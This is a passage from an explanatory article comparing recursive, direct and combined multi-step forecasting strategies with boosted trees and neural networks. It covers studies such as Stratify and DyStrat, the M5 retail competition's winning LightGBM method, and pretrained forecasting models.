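*Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) found that the principle does not always hold. It forecasts weekly disease counts with a neural network that predicts a whole distribution and simulates many future paths. This recursive model was more accurate than a direct version at every step. The paper also proves that the error in the model's forecast distribution grows at most with the square root of the horizon. The result does not extend to recursion that feeds back a single forecast, because the model's recursion uses sample paths, which avoid plug-in error.

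### Forecasting in blocks or all at once

In an experiment by Kostromina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2025), boosted trees did best with recursion in blocks. Their paper, *Tsururu*, introduces a Python library of forecasting strategies. They used 96 weeks of weekly influenza data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to forecast the next 24 weeks. They ran each strategy with several combinations of other settings, such as whether the model received the date as an input. The table gives each strategy's average rank among the four and its median absolute error.

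| Strategy, boosted trees | Average rank | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion in blocks of six weeks | 1.89 | 1.582 |
| All 24 weeks at once | 2.44 | 1.607 |
| One-step recursion | 2.78 | 1.607 |
| One model with the step number as an input | 2.89 | 1.621 |

On a single dataset, the best and worst medians differ by about 2.5%. The ranks are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that they average about nine combinations of settings. If so, ranks this far apart would arise about a third of the time even if the four strategies were equally good. The table also omits a direct strategy with a separate model for each week, although the library supports one.

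The best run with boosted trees used the strategy with the worst median, which gives the trees the step number as an input. Its error was 0.792, half the median for that strategy. It was the third-best combination of model and strategy in the study, which also tested several neural networks. For this ranking, Kostromina and colleagues also tried dividing each series by its latest value instead of standardising it. This probably explains most of the improvement, since the strategies differed so little. Dividing by the latest value lets a tree forecast a larger epidemic than any it has seen.

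On the cash withdrawals, nearest neighbours also did best when they forecast several days at once. The best set-up had an error of 18.8% when it forecast all 56 days together, compared with 19.1% for recursion and 20.1% for the direct strategy. A rank test on the 111 series found no significant difference between the first two, but both were significantly better than the direct strategy. In the second test period, forecasting all the days together was also significantly better than recursion.

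DirRec did worst. When the forecasters left seasonal patterns in the data, its error was about 45% in some set-ups, twice that of the other strategies. A likely reason is that nearest neighbours weight every input equally, and DirRec adds an input at each step. A tree can ignore unhelpful inputs, which may be why DirRec had the lowest error of the three individual strategies for single car types.

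### The best of a larger set

*Stratify* is the largest of these comparisons and includes random forests. It generalises rectify, in which direct models correct the errors of a recursive forecast. Green and colleagues allow any strategy in either stage:

1. A base strategy forecasts the whole horizon. It can be recursive, direct or DirRec, with any block length that divides the horizon evenly.
2. A second strategy, chosen from the same list, forecasts the errors of the base strategy.
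3. The final forecast is the sum of the two.

For example, with a horizon of 80 steps, the base model might recursively forecast two blocks of 40 steps and the second stage forecast all 80 errors at once.

Green and colleagues tested this on 18 datasets, including traffic, electricity, weather and exchange rates. They reduced each dataset to one series and used 160 lags to forecast 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps ahead. They trained on the first 80% of the data and kept 10% for validation and 10% for testing. With three random seeds, each type of model had 216 runs.

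The experiment does not compare recursive and direct random forests. It ran the full set of strategies only for a simple neural network. For random forests and the other models, both stages were recursive, with blocks from one step up to the whole horizon, because direct models would have taken too long to train. At a horizon of 80, transformers, a type of neural network, would have required more than 86,400 models.

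For each run, they divided the lowest squared error among the new two-stage strategies by the lowest among the existing strategies. For random forests, this ratio averaged 0.95, and a new strategy had the lowest error in 70% of runs. The table shows results for some of the individual datasets.

| Dataset | Error ratio, random forest | Runs won by a new strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly illness counts | 0.65 | 100% |
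| Artificial chaotic series | 0.74 | 100% |
| Road traffic (PEMS08) | 0.90 | 100% |
| Electricity use | 0.93 | 100% |
| Road traffic (METR-LA) | 1.00 | 10% |
| Exchange rates | 1.02 | 8% |
| Electricity transformer (ETTm2) | 1.05 | 8% |

Much of the average gain comes from two datasets, the illness counts and the artificial series. Without them, the gain falls from 5% to about 2%. The illness series has only 966 weeks, so its test period is about 97 weeks, enough for only about 18 overlapping forecasts of 80 weeks.

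The comparison also favours the new strategies because there are more of them. For forests, the four possible block lengths at ten steps give four existing strategies and at least 12 new ones. At 80 steps there are ten existing strategies and at least 90 new ones. If all strategies were equally good and ranked at random, a new one would come first in at least 75% of runs at ten steps and 90% at 80. Winning 70% of runs is therefore not evidence that the new strategies are better.

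The same reasoning applies to the size of the gain. If chance alone made the strategies' errors vary with a standard deviation of 3%, the best of 12 strategies would beat the best of 4 by about 2% on average, and the best of 90 would beat the best of 10 by about 3%. This advantage would disappear if the forecaster chose one strategy from each set using the validation data and compared the two on the test data. Green and colleagues do not describe doing this, so both minimum errors probably come from the test data.

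Other results suggest some of the gain is real. The new strategies won every run on nine datasets and at most 10% of runs on four others. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern, although the three seeds share the same test data. Green and colleagues also ranked individual strategies across all the datasets, which avoids comparing the best of a larger set with the best of a smaller one. The best strategy for forests was the example above, which has a base of two half-length blocks and a correction for the whole horizon. The top new strategies ranked significantly better than half of the existing ones.

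Among forests, no existing strategy ranked significantly better than any other, from one-step recursion to forecasting the whole horizon at once. The same was true of the neural network, for which the test also included direct models. Green and colleagues conclude in the 2025 journal version that no strategy is consistently best.

### How much the strategy matters

Other choices often changed the error more than the choice of forecasting strategy did. On the cash withdrawal data, removing the weekly and monthly patterns before training cut the error from 20.7% to 18.8% when forecasting all days at once, a reduction of 9%. In the final set-up, the difference in error between that strategy and recursion was less than 2%.

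On the influenza data, boosted trees had a median error of 1.565 when they used only each series' own lags and 1.625 when they also used the other series. This 4% gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst strategies. Adding calendar inputs made the forecasts slightly worse.

In *Stratify*, the type of model mattered most. On the PEMS08 traffic data, the best ten-step forest had a squared error of 14.7, compared with 84 for the simple neural network. On one of the electricity transformer datasets, the network did better, with an error of 1.9 to the forest's 3.2. No forecasting strategy made up for these differences.

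### Choosing or averaging strategies

If no strategy is always best, the forecaster can choose one based on past results. This worked for the cash withdrawal data, where the strategies ranked in nearly the same order in both test periods. Chance had less influence on each ranking because there were 111 series.

Validation rankings were a less reliable guide to test rankings on the influenza data. A neural network that forecast all 24 weeks at once was the best combination on the validation data but came fourth on the test data, although its error was only 1.6% higher than the winner's. The boosted trees with the step number as an input rose from ninth to third. The top combinations' errors were about three times as large in the test period as in the validation period, so the two periods probably covered very different influenza seasons. Validating forecasts of a yearly pattern requires several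 seasons of data, and a single validation period contains one or two.

Averaging the forecasts of several strategies avoids having to choose one. In the car study, the average of the direct, recursive and DirRec forecasts had the lowest error at the three middle levels, beating the best individual strategy by 4% to 16%, even though DirRec was the worst of the three at each of those levels. This can happen because the strategies' errors partly cancel. At the brand level, where two of the three forecasts were poor, the average was worse than recursion alone.

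For single car types, the best method averaged direct and recursive models trained on several different groups of series, an idea from the M5 competition. It scored 0.418, compared with 0.478 for DirRec, the best individual strategy. Choosing the groups by their error on past data helped, since the same method with groups fixed by the product hierarchy scored 0.469.

A more ambitious approach selects a strategy separately for each forecast. Green, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Series Classification for Dynamic Strategies in Multi-Step Forecasting*, call their method DyStrat. It works as follows:

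1. Train a forecasting model with every candidate strategy.
2. For each window of past values in the training data, record which strategy forecast the following values best.
3. Train a classifier to predict the winning strategy from the window.
4. For a new forecast, give the latest window to the classifier and use the strategy that it picks.

DyStrat's best classifier was a type of random forest, but its forecasting models were small neural networks. On ten datasets, three of them artificial, DyStrat beat the best fixed strategy 94% of the time and cut the squared error by 11% on average. The best fixed strategy was chosen by its test error, which nobody could have known in advance, so this comparison favours the older methods, unlike the one in *Stratify*.

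DyStrat's classifiers picked the best strategy for 40% to 58% of windows. DirRec, the fixed strategy that was most often best, was best for only about 12%. DyStrat reduced error by 24% at ten steps and 9% at 160. At 160 steps the classifier has more candidates to choose from, which makes its task harder. When Green and colleagues removed the best fixed strategy from DyStrat's candidates, DyStrat still beat that strategy on five of six datasets.

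There is reason to expect similar gains with trees, because recursion with a tree has the largest errors when a forecast falls near a threshold with a large jump, and whether this happens depends on the latest values. A classifier might learn to recognise windows where this is likely and use a direct model for them. But Green and colleagues label the windows with the data they use to train the forecasting models. A deep forest reproduces its training data almost exactly, so its errors there are a poor guide to which strategy will forecast better. With trees, the labels should come from data held back from training.

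DyStrat also needs every candidate model, including all the direct ones, so it takes far more computation to train than recursion alone. Green and colleagues compared it only with fixed strategies. A simple average of the same candidates would need no classifier, and the car results suggest it would be harder to beat than the fixed strategies.

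## What did the M5 retail competition show?

The M5 Accuracy competition ran on the data-science contest website Kaggle from March to June 2020, and 5,507 teams entered. Many forecasters tried both the recursive and direct strategies with boosted trees on the same data.

### The task and the score

Entrants forecast 28 days of unit sales for 30,490 product-and-store combinations. The organisers, Makridakis and colleagues, summed these forecasts by product, department, category, store and state. This gave 42,840 series at 12 levels of aggregation, from one product in one store to the total for all ten stores.

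The competition had two rounds, and only the second counted. Until the end of May, entrants could submit forecasts for days 1,914 to 1,941 and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers then released the actual sales for those days, and entrants forecast days 1,942 to 1,969 without feedback.

The score for one series is its typical forecast error over the 28 days, based on squared errors, divided by the typical day-to-day change in its history. Lower scores are better. The organisers weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars and gave all 12 levels equal weight. The top nine levels contain only 154 series but carry 75% of the weight.

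An entrant who forecasts single products and adds them up therefore has to avoid errors that many products share. Suppose each of the 30,490 forecasts has an error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The error in the total then has a standard deviation of about 175 units if the errors are unrelated, and about 3,050 units if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01.

Most of the leading methods that Makridakis and colleagues could examine used LightGBM. The strongest of the organisers' 24 benchmarks used exponential smoothing to forecast each product in each shop, then summed those forecasts to get the totals. Only 7.5% of teams beat it, but all of the top 50 beat it by at least 14%. Their advantage came mainly from the larger totals. On average, the top 50 improved on the benchmark by 40% for total sales but by only about 3% at the three levels for individual products, where sales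 are most erratic.

### The winning method

YeonJun In, an undergraduate in South Korea, won the competition. In and Jung (2022), in *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling*, describe the method, which works as follows:

1. Divide the training table in three ways: by store (10 groups), by store and product category (30 groups), and by store and department (70 groups).
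2. Train a recursive LightGBM model on each of the 110 groups.
3. Train a second LightGBM model on each group, without recursion.
4. Forecast each product in each store with the six models that cover it, and take the plain average.
5. Add up the averages to forecast the larger totals.

The 220 models scored 0.520, 22.4% better than the benchmark's score of about 0.67. YeonJun In tested the design on the last four 28-day windows of the training data and measured both the average error and how much the errors varied. The recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable than the direct models, so In combined the two kinds.

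In and Jung call their non-recursive models "direct", but each one forecasts all 28 days using only old lags, according to Ma and Fildes (2021) in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*. Training a separate model for each day would have taken 28 models per group and 3,190 in all.

Even so, the method takes a lot of computation. Wellens, Udenio and Boute, in *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting*, count 660,000 trees, or about 3,000 per model. They estimate that the same design would need 231,000 models for Walmart's 10,500 stores. They trace the method to a recursive model for single stores that another entrant had shared on Kaggle during the competition. Many entrants studied that code, so the number of recursive entries near the top is weak evidence that recursion is better.

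### Why averaging two forecasts can help

Suppose two forecasts have errors that average zero, with standard deviations a and b and correlation ρ. The expected squared error of their average is

(a² + b² + 2ρab)/4

The table shows this for two equally good forecasts, each with a squared error of 100, and for a pair in which the second forecast has a squared error of 144.

| Correlation of the errors | Average of 100 and 100 | Average of 100 and 144 |
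|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 31 |
| 0 | 50 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 91 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 115 |

Averaging two equally good forecasts halves the squared error if their errors are uncorrelated. For the unequal pair, the average beats the better forecast only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.65. Averaging does not reduce an error that both forecasts share, such as missing a general rise in sales.

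Combining recursive models with models that use old lags is promising because they tend to fail for different reasons. A recursive model feeds its own errors into later forecasts, while a model with old lags misses changes from the last four weeks.

In gave all six models equal weight. *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization* (Lee and Lee, 2026) notes that a simple average often outperforms complex weighting schemes. One likely reason is that the forecaster has to estimate the weights, and estimates from only four past windows would be unreliable.

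### The winner's parts, tested separately

The official result is one score for the whole combination, but Ma and Fildes ran the winning code on five consecutive 28-day windows and scored each part. The public leaderboard used window 4, and the final ranking used window 5. The last column is the mean of the five scores.

| Models | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, by store | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.645 | 0.474 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
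| Recursive, by store and category | 0.580 | 0.647 | 0.612 | 0.513 | 0.579 | 0.586 |
| Recursive, by store and department | 0.577 | 0.626 | 0.564 | 0.569 | 0.548 | 0.577 |
| Old lags, by store | 0.739 | 0.728 | 0.553 | 0.773 | 0.525 | 0.664 |
| Old lags, by store and category | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0.593 | 0.757 | 0.547 | 0.695 |
| Old lags, by store and department | 0.824 | 0.779 | 0.623 | 0.852 | 0.599 | 0.735 |
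| Average of all six | 0.617 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.634 | 0.518 | 0.584 |

In windows 1, 2 and 4, every set of recursive models was more accurate than every set that used old lags. In the window that decided the competition, the most accurate set used old lags. The combination of all six sets beat each of them in windows 3 and 5, but at least one recursive set beat the combination in each of the other three windows. Over all five windows, the recursive models by store and department were slightly more accurate than the combination, though nobody could have known that in advance.

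Averaging the six parts improved the forecast of total sales much more in window 5 than in window 4. In window 5 the parts had an average score of 0.33 for the total, and their combination scored 0.20, so their errors partly cancelled. In window 4 the figures were 0.56 and 0.54, so the errors must have been mostly in the same direction that month.

Ma and Fildes also trained two models on all ten stores together, one recursive and one with old lags. For single products in single stores, the recursive model was more accurate in all five windows, by 0.6% to 3.3%. On the overall score, the better model varied by window. The recursive model had 27% less error in window 4, while the model with old lags had 23% less in window 5, where its score of 0.510 would have won the competition. Their average scores over the five windows were nearly equal, at 0.612 and 0.608.

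The swings come from errors that many products share. Ma and Fildes reduced them by forecasting the 70 store-and-department totals with LightGBM and dividing each total among its products according to recent sales. That model averaged 0.563 and never scored worse than 0.631. On these data, the level of aggregation seems to matter more than the choice between recursion and old lags.

### High-ranked entries with one strategy

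Several entrants came close to the winner without mixing strategies.

| Place | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | LightGBM by store with no past sales among its inputs, adjusted with a neural network's forecasts of larger totals | 0.528 |
| 3 | 43 recursive neural networks, averaged | 0.536 |
| 4 | LightGBM without recursion, one model for each store and week (40 models) | 0.536 |
| 5 | Recursive LightGBM, one model per department (7 models), rescaled afterwards | 0.536 |

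The fourth-placed entry, without recursion, and the fifth-placed entry, with it, have the same score to three decimals. This comparison does not isolate the effect of recursion, because the two entrants also chose different loss functions, groups of series and validation periods. In addition, the fifth-placed entrant multiplied the forecasts so that each department in each store kept its average sales from the previous 28 days. This corrects drift in the overall level, which is one of the ways recursion can fail.

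The second-placed method did not need recursion because its trees used only calendar and price inputs, and a neural network supplied the trend. It did well on the large totals but ranked 48th among the top 50 methods for sales of single products in single stores, where a product's recent sales are useful.

Fully direct forecasting, with a separate model for each of the 28 days, also did respectably. One such entry, in the code repository *kaggle m5*, finished in the top 4% with fewer than 300 lines of code and fairly basic inputs.

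### One choice among many

*Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods* (Bojer, 2022) divides such methods into 13 components, including the multi-step strategy, the inputs, the loss function, the pooling of series, the validation scheme and any adjustment afterwards. Two entries that differ in strategy usually differ in most of the other components too, so one cannot tell from their ranks what the strategy contributed.

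Bojer also lists three strategies from Kaggle that were missing from the standard academic classification:

- One model per seasonal period, such as the fourth-placed entrant's model for each week.
- One model with the step number as an input, which won the parallel M5 competition on forecasting uncertainty.
- One model with only old lags, which Bojer calls naive because it discards the latest information. It supplied half of the winning combination.

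Bojer recommends ablation tests, in which the researcher changes or removes one component, keeps the rest fixed and measures the effect. Ma and Fildes come closest to testing the strategy this way, but their two models also differ in their inputs. Their result therefore combines the harm of feeding back predictions with the benefit of seeing recent sales. A test that included a separate direct model for each day could distinguish these two effects.

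Januschowski and colleagues attribute the success of trees in M5 to good default settings, fast training and loss functions that suit sales with many zeros. They do not discuss recursive and direct forecasting. None of the top entrants reported changing the LightGBM code, so inputs, tuning and the combination of models decided the ranking. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) describes an entry in the gold-medal range and credits its success mainly to a diverse set of models and careful validation.

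*Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* rejects recursion as "disastrously inaccurate" without testing it, and that claim is too strong. In Ma and Fildes's experiment on the same Walmart data, recursion was more accurate for single products in every window. Someone who looked only at total sales in window 5 might still think recursion was disastrously inaccurate, because its error there was nearly three times the other model's.

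### How far the results reach

Ma and Fildes conclude that the final ranking was "somewhat of a lottery" because it depended on a single four-week window. The fourth-placed entrant scored between 0.509 and 0.656 in their own tests on earlier windows and did not expect to rank so high. The public leaderboard could also lead a team to choose the worse model. A team that used window 4 to choose between the two models trained on all stores would have picked recursion and scored 0.660 instead of 0.510 in window 5.

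Information about the entries is also incomplete, because Makridakis and colleagues obtained descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 methods and know even less about the thousands of others. If recursion failed badly for many lower-ranked teams, the published record would not show it.

The M5 data all come from ten stores of one retailer in three US states. An earlier Kaggle competition covered 54 Ecuadorian grocery stores with a 16-day horizon. According to Wellens and colleagues, its winner combined neural networks and LightGBM and used different models for each day ahead. Recursion was therefore not necessary to win there, but as in M5, the winning method differed from its rivals in many other ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of recursion.

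### Boosted trees and pretrained models

The M5 results also reflect the state of the field in 2020, when trees were ahead of neural networks partly because they needed less expert tuning. Januschowski and colleagues compared probabilistic forecasts for individual products in individual stores by their error, averaged over several quantiles. The winner of the uncertainty competition, which used LightGBM, scored 0.336. A neural network called DeepAR scored 0.440 with its default settings and 0.347 after Januschowski and colleagues changed the assumed distribution of sales.

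Since then, developers have released pretrained forecasting models, which are neural networks trained once on a very large collection of series that can then forecast a new series without further training. By 2025, these models led general benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval, ahead of statistical methods and neural networks trained on each dataset separately. However, the original GIFT-Eval comparison did not include boosted trees, so it does not show how pretrained models would compare with carefully prepared LightGBM models like those that did well in M5.

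Inputs other than past sales account for part of the difference. In M5, adding promotions and special events to one exponential-smoothing benchmark reduced its error by about 6%. Many early pretrained models used only a series' past values, but Chronos-2, which Amazon released in October 2025, also accepts inputs such as planned prices. Boosted trees remain a strong choice for a retailer with millions of training rows and informative inputs. A pretrained model has a clearer advantage when a retailer has few series or short histories, because it needs no training data from the retailer.

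Pretrained models also have to forecast many steps ahead. Amazon's first Chronos model, from 2024, forecasts recursively by simulating sample paths, while its successor Chronos-Bolt forecasts many steps at once.
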